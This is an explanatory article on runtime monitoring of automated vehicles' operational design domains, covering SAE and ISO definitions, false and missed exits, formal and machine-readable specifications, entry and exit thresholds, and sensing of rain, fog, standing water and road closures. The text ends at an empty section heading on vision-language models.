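# Runtime monitoring of the operational design domain in automated vehicles

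## What an operational design domain is and what a monitor must establish

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, including steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its developers designed it to work. An ODD can restrict a vehicle to particular streets, to daylight, to speeds below a set maximum, or to dry weather and light rain. An ODD monitor is the function that checks, while the vehicle is driving, whether current conditions satisfy those restrictions.

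The vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives with varying amounts of help. An ADS starts at Level 3, where it does all the driving but may prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such person and stops the vehicle itself if it has to abandon a trip. Levels 1 to 4 all have an ODD, but Level 5 has none. In the September 2026 revision of J3016 (SAE International, 2026), the short label for Level 4 begins "automated driving under defined conditions".

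The first edition of J3016, from January 2014, did not include the ODD. It used the term "driving modes", which SAE International later advised against because it is imprecise and leaves out many of the conditions that matter. DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a methods paper from the French transport ministry, traces the present wording to a definition that the US Department of Transportation put forward in 2016, which covered road types, speed range, weather and time of day. In 2017 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, encouraged companies to document an ODD for every system they tested or deployed on public roads.

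A hypothetical Level 4 driverless taxi is designed for light rain, adequate visibility and mapped roads that are open to traffic. ISO's draft *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022) defines light rain as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour, and the taxi has the same limit. SAE International states that a system works as designed only when all the conditions in its ODD are met at the same time. The taxi is therefore outside its ODD in rain of 6 millimetres an hour, even with clear visibility and a good map.

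### Why a driverless vehicle needs written limits

Human drivers also have limits, but these are rarely written down. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, explains that manufacturers have always been able to build conventional vehicles for a very wide range of roads because the driver handled the weather and traffic. A driver who runs into thick fog slows down or pulls into a lay-by without needing to know the visibility in metres. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out that we expect people to do what is "reasonable", but that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to formulate as requirements for a machine. An ODD gets around part of this problem by replacing the judgement "too foggy to drive" with a condition that software can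 check.

The definition of Level 5 relies heavily on that unwritten judgement. SAE International had to define a system without an ODD by comparison with people, requiring it to cope wherever a typically skilled human driver reasonably could. J3016 gives white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice as examples of conditions in which a Level 5 vehicle, like a human driver, would have to pull over and wait.

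A vehicle may be able to drive well outside its ODD. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may set the limits for business reasons, such as revenue or its appetite for risk. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) adds that leaving the ODD may reduce performance without causing a safety problem. The taxi might drive well in rain of 3 millimetres an hour, but its developers have not committed to that and may have no evidence for it.

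Vehicles will reach the edge of their ODD in ordinary service. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), the published version of the draft, acknowledges that no practical ODD definition covers everything a vehicle may meet where it operates, and it asks developers to build in a fallback for when the vehicle leaves its ODD. A minimal risk manoeuvre is how the ADS brings the vehicle to a safe stop, and a minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state in which the manoeuvre ends. The taxi might switch on its hazard lights, steer to the hard shoulder, park and call for help. J3016 allows a system to operate outside its ODD for as long as the fallback takes, which is sensible because the rain may continue while the taxi looks for a place to stop. However, a taxi that detects the rain late has to carry out the manoeuvre in weather it was not designed for.

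### Two questions and four combinations

Anyone who builds or evaluates a monitor has to distinguish whether the conditions of the operational design domain hold from the driving system's estimate of whether they hold.

A monitor compares the ODD with the current operational domain (COD), the conditions around the vehicle at that moment. The ISO draft requires the ADS itself to make this comparison, so that it can decide whether to start a minimal risk manoeuvre or ask a person to take over. Some laws, including the French traffic code, also require a takeover request once the conditions of use are no longer met.

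The second question concerns system belief, which covers what the internal state of the ADS implies about the conditions and whether the ADS is operating as if it were inside its ODD. "Belief" here does not imply consciousness. The taxi's belief includes its stored rainfall estimate and the fact that its planning software is still in normal driving mode.

The ADS's belief about the weather matters because the weather affects the vehicle's response only through that belief. To show how J3016 handles conditions that change quickly, SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway system whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues with the help of a digital map and the vehicle ahead. When they later fade for longer, it asks the person to take over. Only the second case calls for fallback, and the ADS determines which case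 it is in.

The taxi can wrongly treat itself as inside its ODD for more than one reason. Suppose rain is falling at 6 millimetres an hour, which is over the limit. The taxi may estimate 1 millimetre and drive on, or it may correctly estimate 6 and drive on because no part of the software compares that figure with the limit. Some measurement errors do not affect the result. If the taxi estimates 2 millimetres when the true figure is 1, it still correctly concludes that the rain is within the limit.

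Setting the true state of the conditions against the system's belief gives four combinations.

| Conditions | System belief | Example with the taxi | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Inside the ODD | Drizzle on an open, mapped street; the taxi treats it as light rain | The trip continues as designed |
| Hold | Outside the ODD (**false exit**) | Drizzle, but spray from a lorry hits the sensors and the taxi treats it as a downpour | The taxi slows or stops without need, perhaps in a traffic lane |
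| Fail | Inside the ODD (**missed exit**) | A cloudburst; the taxi's estimate stays at drizzle | No fallback starts, and the taxi drives on in conditions outside its design |
| Fail | Outside the ODD | A cloudburst, and the taxi recognises it | The taxi begins a suitable response, such as a minimal risk manoeuvre |

A false exit is at least easy to notice, because passengers complain, traffic backs up behind the stopped car, and the operator's records contain a stop with no good cause. It can also be dangerous, because under J3016 a vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its own path of travel rather than at the roadside.

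A missed exit is more serious than a false exit and harder to find. By definition, the ADS has not detected the exit, so it starts no fallback and may log no warning. Most missed exits probably end without harm, because the cloudburst passes or the street turns out to be manageable, and the operator never hears of them. Others end badly, as when Waymo's driverless taxis drove into floodwater in 2026. A developer can always reduce missed exits by making the taxi start its fallback on weaker evidence, but this causes more false exits, which interrupt trips unnecessarily.

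### The monitor has only estimates

The first column of the table takes the true conditions as given, but no monitor has access to them. ISO defines the COD as the conditions that exist in the immediate vicinity of the vehicle, whereas Shakeri describes ODD monitoring as a check on the COD "measured by an AV's sensors". Measurement error can make the measured conditions differ from the actual ones, and Shakeri leaves open how a monitor should guard against this. Some conditions may not be measured at all, such as smoke, Shakeri's example, for which a vehicle may have no detector.

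One answer is to write the ODD around what the system can perceive. DGITM takes this approach, allowing only terms that the system, or supporting equipment outside the vehicle, can measure and observe. This makes the ODD checkable, but smoke will still dim a camera image even if the ODD does not mention it.

Even when a condition is observable in principle, a vehicle may fail to observe it on the road. DGITM notes that clear recognition of objects at the edge of an ODD depends on perception working normally, and that in practice faults, fog, rain and changes of light disrupt it. The conditions that an ODD excludes are often the ones that degrade the sensors a vehicle would use to detect them. For example, a camera may measure heavy rain poorly because the rain obscures its view.

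Saying that a condition holds therefore means only that some estimate puts it within the limit. The reliability of that estimate depends on its source. If the monitor reads the same camera as the driving software, dirt on the lens can mislead both in the same way, and the operator cannot detect the error by comparing them. An independent estimate uses sensors, data or software that the ADS does not use for its own estimate. For the taxi's rain limit, it could come from a weather radar feed. Radar averages over an area and can miss a downpour on a single street, but dirt on the taxi's lens does not affect it.

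Independent observations are easier to get for some conditions than for others. Dario and colleagues describe how conventional safety monitors use redundant sources of observation to infer the state of a system or its surroundings, then check that state against a rule. They add that this becomes particularly difficult for complex tasks such as computer vision, where there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network. A monitor can get rainfall and map position from a second source, but only another trained network may be able to judge whether a dark patch ahead is wet tarmac or deep water, and two networks trained on similar images may well make similar mistakes.

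Leahy and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem for autonomous systems in general. Such a system uses an internal abstraction of its surroundings to make decisions, and they write that it is not clear how to verify that the abstraction matches what it should represent. They call for methods to distinguish a system that has left its operating envelope from one whose model misrepresents the envelope. In the taxi, a rainfall reading of 6 millimetres an hour could come from heavy rain or from a faulty sensor on a dry evening. If a second estimate disagrees with the first, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

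### How an ODD monitor differs from fault monitoring and obstacle detection

Suppose the taxi's front radar fails on a dry afternoon. The weather, visibility and roads are all still within the ODD, so an ODD monitor has no exit to detect. Detecting the failure is the job of a fault monitor, which checks the vehicle's own components. J3016 gives a similar Level 3 example in which a radar fault prevents the system from reliably detecting objects in its path, so the system slows down and prompts the person to take over. The outcome is similar to that of an ODD exit, but the cause is inside the vehicle.

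A cyclist who swerves in front of the taxi does not take it outside its ODD, because its developers designed it for city streets with cyclists. An ODD monitor should therefore not raise an alert. Noticing the cyclist and braking belong to the part of driving that SAE International calls object and event detection and response. J3016 lists four kinds of monitoring, which cover the user, the driving environment, the vehicle's performance and the automation's own performance. None of them is defined as comparing current conditions with the ODD. "Monitoring the driving environment" means watching for objects and events, although the name suggests such a comparison.

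DGITM gives a practical reason for keeping such hazards out of the ODD. If the ODD listed the hazards that a system could manage, the system would be highly automated for some hazards and only partly automated for others, and a driver could not predict when it would hand back control. Nobody can expect drivers to memorise the manageable hazards for each car they use. DGITM admits, though, that hazards and ODD attributes are not fully separate, because visibility and traffic density are ordinary ODD attributes that also affect how well a system detects hazards.

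Faults can also change which conditions are acceptable. If its radar fails, the taxi might still be fit for dry streets in daylight but not for drizzle at night. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) summarises a design by Colwell and colleagues in which health monitors check the vehicle's systems and pass their results to a manager. The manager works out a restricted operational domain, a smaller set of permitted conditions for a vehicle with reduced abilities, and a supervisor then selects the operating mode. The fault monitor and the ODD monitor remain separate functions in such a design, but the fault monitor's results can change the limits that the ODD monitor has to check.

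All of these checks can also miss a failure of the machine-learning model itself. Dario and colleagues, whose test case is an aircraft system that finds the runway in camera images, warn that ODD monitors may overlook such failures when they occur within the permitted conditions. They distinguish ODD monitoring from out-of-distribution monitoring, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, and from out-of-model-scope monitoring, which looks for inputs on which the particular model will fail, whether or not they resemble the training data. For example, in light drizzle, on an open and mapped street, with every component in working order, the taxi's vision network may still fail to recognise a pedestrian behind an umbrella. An ODD monitor that returned "inside" at that moment would be correct.

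## Writing the operating conditions so that software can check them

To turn a phrase such as "motorways in reasonable weather" into a condition that software can check, developers need a list of attributes, a definition and a unit for each, limits on their values, and rules for combining the limits.

### Attributes and their definitions

A developer can take the list of attributes from a taxonomy such as ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which sorts them into three groups. Scenery elements, such as road types, lanes, junctions and signs, have a fixed location. Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, lighting and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. A movable bridge counts as scenery because its location stays fixed even when it opens for a ship.

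Developers turn the taxonomy into an ODD by writing statements that include a condition, exclude it, or permit it only if another condition is met. ISO gives a conditional example in which a vehicle's maximum speed is 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. The taxonomy is a hierarchy, and permitting an attribute permits everything beneath it. Permitting "rainfall" without a limit therefore includes very heavy rain.

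Defining the operating conditions takes more work than listing them. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification, requires developers to state rainfall in millimetres an hour, along with the period and area over which they average it. The period matters because rainfall can change within seconds. Ten seconds at 60 mm/h followed by fifty dry seconds gives a one-minute average of 10 mm/h, so a vehicle with a 10 mm/h limit would pass a check based on that average even after driving through a short downpour.

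Visibility also needs a definition, and Khastgir takes one from meteorology, where it is the distance over which air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. This definition suits cameras better than radar, which works at other wavelengths, but a camera may still fail to detect a dark tyre at that distance.

Named classes are convenient but coarse. Light rain ends at 2.5 mm/h, and Khastgir suggests calling rain moderate from there up to 7.6 mm/h and heavy up to 50 mm/h. With only these classes, a developer whose vehicle can handle 10 mm/h must either exclude some rain that the vehicle can handle or allow rain up to five times its limit. Simple checklists have a similar weakness. They can record that motorways are acceptable, but have no good place to add that this applies only when it is dry.

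### A specification that returns true or false

Shakeri describes mathematically how to turn attributes into a test. Each attribute has a data type, which is the set of values it can take. Speed is a number, the presence of pedestrians is true or false, and road type is one of several names. An interpretation assigns every attribute a value at a time *t* and a place (*x*, *y*). The operational domain is the set of all possible combinations of values, and the ODD is a subset of it.

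A statement compares one attribute with one value, such as "road type = motorway". A specification joins statements with "and" (∧) and "not" (¬), and returns true or false for any complete set of values. Monitoring the ODD then means evaluating the specification on the COD, the values at the vehicle's present time and place:

COD ∈ ODD ⟺ Spec(COD) = true

In words, the vehicle is inside its ODD exactly when the specification returns true for the current values.

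A written operating condition can differ from its formal version in ways that are easy to miss, as Shakeri's example shows. The prose permits motorways without pedestrians at speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula requires a speed *below* 60, so it excludes a vehicle travelling at exactly 60. The difference hardly matters on the road, but a test engineer who checks boundary values needs to know which version is correct.

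Shakeri leaves conditional and time-dependent statements to later work. Conditional statements need little addition, because they can be written with only "and" and "not". For example, "if it is raining, the speed is at most 40" means the same as "it is not the case that it is raining and the speed is above 40". Time-dependent statements are harder. ISO allows a developer to set a boundary such as "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall", and a monitor cannot tell from a single snapshot of the conditions how long the rain has lasted. It needs a timer or a record of earlier values.

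### A worked example: the motorway robotaxi

A second invented vehicle will serve as the example from here on. It is a Level 4 robotaxi for motorways, and its limits are looser than those of the city taxi above, which could drive only in light rain. The robotaxi may drive at up to 100 km/h, in rain of at most 10 mm/h, with visibility of at least 150 metres, with no standing water across its lane, and on a mapped road that is open to traffic. As a formula:

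Inside = (*v* ≤ 100) ∧ (*r* ≤ 10) ∧ (*d* ≥ 150) ∧ ¬*w* ∧ *m* ∧ *o*

Here *v* is the vehicle's speed in km/h, *r* is rainfall in mm/h and *d* is visibility in metres. The other three variables are true or false: *w* is true when standing water lies across the lane, *m* when the vehicle's map shows the road as a motorway, and *o* when the road is open to traffic.

| Attribute | Permitted | Scene A: steady evening rain | Scene B: just after a cloudburst |
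|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (*v*) | At most 100 km/h | 95: true | 90: true |
| Rainfall (*r*) | At most 10 mm/h | 6: true | 1: true |
| Visibility (*d*) | At least 150 m | 400: true | 900: true |
| Water across lane (*w*) | None | None: true | Present: **false** |
| Mapped motorway (*m*) | Yes | Yes: true | Yes: true |
| Open to traffic (*o*) | Yes | Yes: true | Yes: true |
| **Whole formula** | | **True: inside** | **False: outside** |

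The weather in scene B is better than in scene A, so a monitor that checked only rainfall and visibility would have missed this exit.

### Machine-readable formats

Six attributes fit on one line, but a full ODD is far longer, and regulators, test engineers and onboard software all need to read the same version of it. In April 2025, the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM), whose members include car manufacturers and their suppliers, released a standard for this purpose, OpenODD 1.0.0. ASAM (2025) describes OpenODD as a data model that developers can write out in several formats, including spreadsheets, YAML (a plain-text format of indented names and values) and a language for test scenarios. The model covers the COD as well as the ODD, so a developer can describe the limits and the current conditions in the same terms.

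Volkswagen is applying OpenODD to its Level 4 ID Buzz, which it is testing in cities including Hamburg, Oslo and Austin (Iggulden, 2026, *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM's Technical Seminar 2026*). Andreas Richter, the Volkswagen engineer who presented the work, said that ODD definitions were originally meant for scenario-based testing but are now also needed for approval and operation.

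A formal syntax does not prevent mistakes. An earlier ASAM concept paper compared two draft syntaxes, using the example of a vehicle whose top speed drops from 80 km/h to 40 km/h in heavy fog. The code in one syntax rules out high speeds in heavy fog, then allows low speeds *except* in heavy fog. Taken literally, it permits no speed in heavy fog.

A logic solver can find errors of this kind. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates YAML descriptions into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that looks for values that make all the formulas true. If Z3 finds none for the ODD alone, the ODD contradicts itself. If it finds none once the current conditions are added, the vehicle is outside the ODD. A check of the ODD alone would miss the fog mistake, because clear-weather scenes still satisfy the ODD. An engineer would find the mistake by adding "heavy fog" and checking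 whether any speed was possible.

The worked example in *VeriODD* is a parking assistant that requires a space longer than 12 metres on a curve. It must not operate when the surface has a puddle or snow and the space is also on the hard shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The solver Z3 found no solution for a 13-metre space on the snowy shoulder of a curve, so the scene was outside the ODD. The same scene passed when Rafie and colleagues checked it against the supported conditions alone. They also timed checks of up to 5,000 scenes against a small ODD and one with 1,000 variables, and the total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of scenes.

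Pkl, a configuration language from Apple, can catch errors in a document that defines the operating conditions before anyone deploys it. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, built templates for the ISO 34503 attributes, with a type and a permitted range for each value. Their template accepts lane speed limits from 0 to 30. When they entered 31, Pkl stopped with an error message that identified the constraint and the line. Some attributes, such as the side of the road on which traffic drives, have no default, so a developer must fill them in. These checks do not compare the document with conditions on the road, and Skoglund and colleagues list runtime validation as future work.

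In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Torens, Gupta and colleagues model an ODD in a graphical tool, export it as YAML and translate it automatically into monitoring code in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. For each limit, the translation produces a "trigger", a rule that raises an alert when a value crosses that limit. They tested the method on a drone that had to stay between 20 and 50 metres up and below 10 m/s while it looked for people on a landing pad, and on a simulated airliner that they deliberately steered out of its limits. In both cases they ran the monitor on recorded logs after the flight, although RTLola can also run on board.

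They could not automate matching each attribute to the right signal. The drone's ODD gave altitude in metres above the ground, but its log gave it in millimetres above sea level. The finished triggers are 200 and 230, which are the original limits of 20 and 50 plus an offset of 180 for the height of the site. Without that correction, the formula would have been right but every verdict based on altitude would have been meaningless. A car has the same problem when a sensor reports speed in metres per second and the ODD uses kilometres per hour.

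### Choosing attributes and limits

Every attribute in the formula needs a measurement, which adds a possible source of false exits. ISO requires an objective measure for each attribute and lets developers leave out attributes that do not affect their system. Shakeri gives the example of a vehicle whose sensors keep working in smoke, so its ODD can ignore smoke. Leaving out an irrelevant attribute is sound engineering, but unless the developers record their reason, a reader of the specification cannot tell whether the omission was deliberate.

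Limits can also depend on one another. Suppose that the robotaxi takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road. From 100 km/h it needs about 124 metres to stop, which is within its 150-metre visibility limit. From 80 km/h it needs about 84 metres. Its developers could therefore have allowed visibility down to 100 metres at speeds up to 80 km/h:

(*d* ≥ 150) ∨ (*d* ≥ 100 ∧ *v* ≤ 80)

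where ∨ means "or". This version would let the robotaxi continue through mist by slowing down, but it gives the developers another combination to test. The robotaxi keeps the simpler limit of 150 metres at every speed.

Conditional limits also raise a question about timing. Under ISO's limits of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in the rain, a vehicle travelling at 70 km/h is outside its ODD as soon as rain starts. Braking gently, at 2 m/s², it needs about four seconds to slow to 40 km/h. The specification has to state whether those four seconds count as an exit. Otherwise, the monitor may start a minimal risk manoeuvre every time it rains.

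Some conditions, such as heavy rain and poor visibility, tend to occur together, but a true-or-false formula cannot express that. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) adds probabilities to the description of an ODD, using automatic trains as the example, so that test cases appear in realistic proportions. This is useful for testing, but the monitor's verdict still depends only on whether each limit holds at the time.

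#### Separate thresholds for leaving and returning

When rainfall is near the limit, it usually fluctuates above and below it. With a single threshold, the robotaxi could switch between "inside the ODD" and "outside the ODD" every few seconds, and it might repeatedly start to pull over and then resume driving. The usual remedy is to use one threshold for leaving the ODD and a stricter one for returning. For example, the robotaxi could leave the ODD when rain exceeds 10 mm/h and return only when it falls to 8 mm/h or less.

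| Rainfall reading (mm/h) | 9.6 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 7.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 10 | Inside | Outside | Inside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Leave above 10, return at 8 or less | Inside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |

The single threshold changes the verdict four times, and the pair of thresholds changes it twice. If Entry is the same formula as the ODD with the stricter limits, the rule is:

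Inside now = Spec(COD) ∧ (Inside before ∨ Entry(COD))

The exit threshold must not be looser than the written limit, or the monitor would miss exits when conditions fall between the two. With the return threshold, the monitor still treats the robotaxi as outside its ODD at 9.8 and 9.7 mm/h, although it is within it. The developers have accepted some false exits like these in exchange for steady behaviour.

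Torens and colleagues put a second pair of limits inside the drone's hard limits to give early warning. The drone's permitted altitude range is 20 to 50 metres, and crossing the inner limits at 25 or 45 metres raises an alert before the drone leaves that range. A car's developers could use one inner limit both to warn of an exit and to decide when the car has returned, although a good warning distance may not be a good return threshold.

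#### Attributes that the vehicle cannot sense

Torens and colleagues point out that a developer can easily write "cobblestone" into a model, but cobblestone may be hard to distinguish from concrete with a sensor. Some terms can be defined by quantities that a vehicle can measure. ASAM's OpenODD concept paper includes a DETERMINE statement for such definitions, which can define heavy rain as a rate above 5 mm/h with drops over 1 mm across.

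Other values can come from outside the vehicle. Khastgir notes that some systems may receive ODD attribute values over a data link, and ISO allows a safety operator or dispatcher to do the monitoring during trials. NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) describes map data, matched to the vehicle's intended path, that help it keep to regional, legal and environmental restrictions. A closure decided in a control room may not be visible from the carriageway until the barriers appear, so the robotaxi could usefully receive the road's status over a data link, although that link adds another possible point of failure.

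The monitor must return a result even when no source can supply a value. Torens and colleagues take the cautious position that the ODD is then undetermined and the vehicle cannot safely use the function that depends on it. They apply the same reasoning to a sensor that fails during operation. In the robotaxi's formula, one false condition makes the result false, whatever the others are. If one condition is unknown and the rest are true, the result is unknown, and the cautious choice is to treat the vehicle as outside its ODD.

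Software can easily treat a missing reading as a favourable one by accident. A solver such as Z3 searches for any values that satisfy the formulas. If the visibility reading is missing, the solver can assign it a value of 200 metres and report that the conditions can be satisfied. That result means only that the vehicle *might* be inside its ODD. To show that it *is* inside, an engineer has to check that no possible value of the missing attribute would put it outside.

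Attributes that the specification does not mention also need a default. Shakeri uses a permissive default, which allows an unmentioned attribute to take any value. ASAM recommends considering a restrictive default for the ODD as a whole, which excludes anything in the taxonomy that the specification does not mention. The robotaxi's formula does not mention ice, so a permissive default would allow the vehicle to drive at 100 km/h on a frozen motorway. A restrictive default would forbid this, but the formula above would still return true because it contains no term for ice. The restrictive default establishes what the developers have committed to, but it protects road users only once someone adds the missing check to the software.

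### Can anyone draw the boundary correctly?

*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, by Marcus Nolte and colleagues, describes public traffic as an open world, in which almost anything can happen at any time. Developers who write an ODD replace that world with a closed one, based on assumptions that may be wrong. They may omit a condition, as the robotaxi's ODD omits ice, or set a limit in the wrong place. Khastgir notes that the effect of rain may depend on drop size as well as rate, so the robotaxi might cope with 12 mm/h of fine rain but struggle in 8 mm/h of large drops.

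More detail does not remove the problem. ASAM accepts that an ODD can be complete only relative to a chosen taxonomy, and no taxonomy is exhaustive. Nolte and colleagues say that a more complex ODD can multiply the possible scenarios until nobody can specify or test them all. A smaller ODD reduces the risk, but they warn that a design conservative enough to eliminate it might leave the vehicle unable to drive almost anywhere.

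Nolte and colleagues argue that uncertain boundaries make monitoring more necessary. Once developers have simplified the driving task by assuming limits, the vehicle's safety depends on those assumptions being true, and a monitor can check the ones that are written down in measurable terms. It can compare rainfall with a limit such as *r* ≤ 10, but it cannot check an assumption of "normal weather". If the vehicle then crashes at 8 mm/h, engineers have evidence that the limit was too high.

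This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, but it covers only the ones that developers thought of. Checking the robotaxi's six conditions will not reveal ice, for example. Nolte and colleagues also want the system to assess how close it is to its limits and how likely it is to cross them. A true-or-false answer is not enough for this, because the formula returns "true" both in 9.9 mm/h of rain and on a dry day.

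A monitor can report the remaining margins alongside the binary verdict. In scene A, rainfall of 6 mm/h leaves 40% of the limit unused, while a speed of 95 km/h leaves only 5%. The smaller margin is not necessarily the more urgent one, because the robotaxi can widen its speed margin at any time by slowing down but cannot control the rain.

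## Measuring whether the conditions hold

Each condition in the robotaxi's formula needs a current value. Wheel sensors give the vehicle's speed, and its position on the map shows whether it is on a mapped motorway. Rainfall, visibility, standing water and the road's status are harder to measure, and no single source covers all four.

Values also go out of date. At 100 km/h the robotaxi covers about 28 metres a second, so a reading that is ten seconds old describes a place 280 metres behind it. The age limits in the table are design choices for this invented vehicle, not figures from a standard.

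| Condition | On-board sources | Off-board sources | Oldest usable value | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | Windscreen sensor, camera, lidar | Weather radar, roadside stations, other vehicles | 10 s on board, 1 min off board | Spray looks like rain; the station is in a different shower |
| Visibility | Pair of cameras, lidar | Roadside visibility meters, other vehicles | 2 s on board, 1 min off board | A dirty lens looks like fog; a fog bank lies between two stations |
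| Standing water | Camera, lidar | Fixed cameras, road operator, other vehicles | 0.5 s on board; a report of water stands until someone clears it | Water looks like wet tarmac |
| Road open | Camera (barriers, signs) | Map service, traffic control centre, roadworks contractor | 1 min | A missing closure notice looks like an open road |

### Rain

Researchers measure rain on test tracks with instruments that cars do not carry. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), a dataset of sensor recordings in artificial rain, relies on weather stations and on disdrometers, which measure the size and number of falling drops. A car's usual rain sensor sits behind the windscreen and detects water on the glass to control the wipers. Even in light drizzle, spray from a lorry can soak the glass, and a faster car runs into more drops each second. To get a figure in millimetres an hour, developers therefore have to calibrate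 the sensor against a rain gauge at a range of speeds.

Artificial rain makes calibration easier to schedule. The German test facility CARISSMA can produce about 104 mm/h, ten times the robotaxi's limit. However, *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) distinguishes the nominal intensity of simulated rain from the equivalent natural rainfall. If a nominal 10 mm/h on the track disturbed a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) only as much as 7 mm/h of natural rain, a monitor calibrated there would report 10 mm/h when natural rain fell at 7 mm/h, and would start to produce false exits well below the limit.

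The same paper reports that rain generally affects radar less than cameras and lidar, although drops still scatter and weaken the radar signal. Radar is therefore useful for driving in rain, but the loss of lidar signal is probably a better indicator of how hard it is raining.

Off-board sources, by contrast, may measure conditions that differ from those at the vehicle. According to *Traffic Management for Connected and Automated Driving*, a study for the Conference of European Directors of Roads, road operators usually put weather stations where the local climate is unusual, such as on bridges that freeze early or in valleys that collect fog. A reading from such a place may not apply a kilometre away. Other vehicles can fill some of the gaps. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes each of the company's driverless taxis as a mobile weather station that shares data with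 the rest of the fleet in its city. This works only on roads where another taxi has driven recently.

### Visibility

*FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, contains light, moderate and dense fog, with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Only the light fog meets the robotaxi's 150-metre minimum, and only by about 15 metres. In uniform fog, the share of light that remains after a distance *d* is exp(−α*d*), where α measures the fog's density. Visibility is the distance at which this share falls to 5%, which is about 3/α. At the robotaxi's limit, α is therefore about 0.02 per metre.

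A pair of cameras can estimate α. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) divides the light that reaches a camera in fog into two parts. Light from the object fades with distance, while "airlight", the daylight that fog scatters towards the camera, grows with distance. Two cameras also give the distance to each object, so software can estimate the density of the fog by fitting an equation to the change in brightness with distance. The equation describes physical light, but almost all earlier methods apply it to pixel values, which are not usually proportional to the light the camera receives, so their estimates can be consistently too high or too low. The method also needs objects in view, and an empty motorway at night may have few of them 150 metres ahead.

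Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and on the way back, so the signal from an object at distance *R* falls as exp(−2α*R*). If fog affects the laser as strongly as visible light, a car 100 metres away returns less than 2% of its clear-air signal when visibility is 150 metres. If the fog's echo is stronger than the car's, the lidar records a false point closer to the sensor. A monitor could treat many near points and a short range as signs of fog, but spray and exhaust fumes can produce the same pattern. CEDR sensibly lists visibility to the eye and visibility to lidar as separate attributes, since a single figure may not describe both.

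### Standing water

*LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) describes current perception systems as largely unable to detect standing water and unable to estimate its depth. Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) explain in *FRED* that water is hard to recognise in camera images because its appearance varies greatly, and that lidar often returns no points from most of its surface.

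Malone and colleagues made a dataset of about 5,340 samples to help others detect water on roads. They drove a car with cameras and a lidar as close as they safely could to water at five sites, mostly after a major flood around Brisbane in early 2025, and recorded the same roads dry months later. Developers can use the dry recordings to build detectors that compare the present scene with a map. For example, if the lidar used to detect tarmac at some spot and now gets no return, water is one explanation.

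A dark surface or an object out of range can also cause a missing return. The dataset stores each missing return as a point at coordinates (0, 0, 0), which is also the position of the lidar. Software that does not filter out these points would place an obstacle inside the sensor.

Detection range is also a problem. The research car's lidar detects a dark surface more than 90% of the time out to 45 metres, but the robotaxi needs about 124 metres to stop from 100 km/h on a wet road. With the same reaction time and braking, a vehicle that could not recognise water until it was 45 metres away would have to drive at about 55 km/h or less to stop before reaching it. Longer-range sensors would help, but a laser beam that hits water at a shallow angle tends to glance off instead of returning to the sensor.

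Off-board flood detection is more developed than on-board detection. *Edge-Based Standing-Water Detection via FSM-Guided Tiering and Multi-Model Consensus* (2026) describes satellites and aircraft that map floods over wide areas, and fixed cameras that watch rivers and roads. Combining ordinary and thermal cameras also allows detection at night. The same paper finds little work on real-time flood detection on board vehicles. A model that estimates depth from photographs might eventually fill that gap, but the one in *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* handles only still images and needs more computing power than a typical car has.

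### Whether the road is open

The vehicle relies on other people to report roadworks. According to CEDR, the main source of this information is often a maintenance contractor, so if the contractor enters it late or incorrectly, the monitor will have a wrong value.

The NDS Association describes a way to deliver such information through the map. A server uses road data, reports from vehicles and, where necessary, human supervision to mark each road or lane as ALLOWED or PROHIBITED for a given driving system. The mark can depend on the time of day, as it would for a lane that changes direction at rush hour. The system must not be activated on a road or lane marked PROHIBITED. ALLOWED means only that the vehicle may go on to check the conditions with its own sensors.

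With only two marks, the operator needs another way to show that the server has no recent information. The lack of a closure notice does not prove that a road is open, because the data link may have failed. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026), which covers checks on a robot's software components, similarly warns that one unanswered query does not prove that a component is absent. The road operator could therefore send a regular message confirming that the road is open. If none arrived for a minute, the robotaxi would treat the road's status as unknown.

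### Vision-language models as ODD sensors

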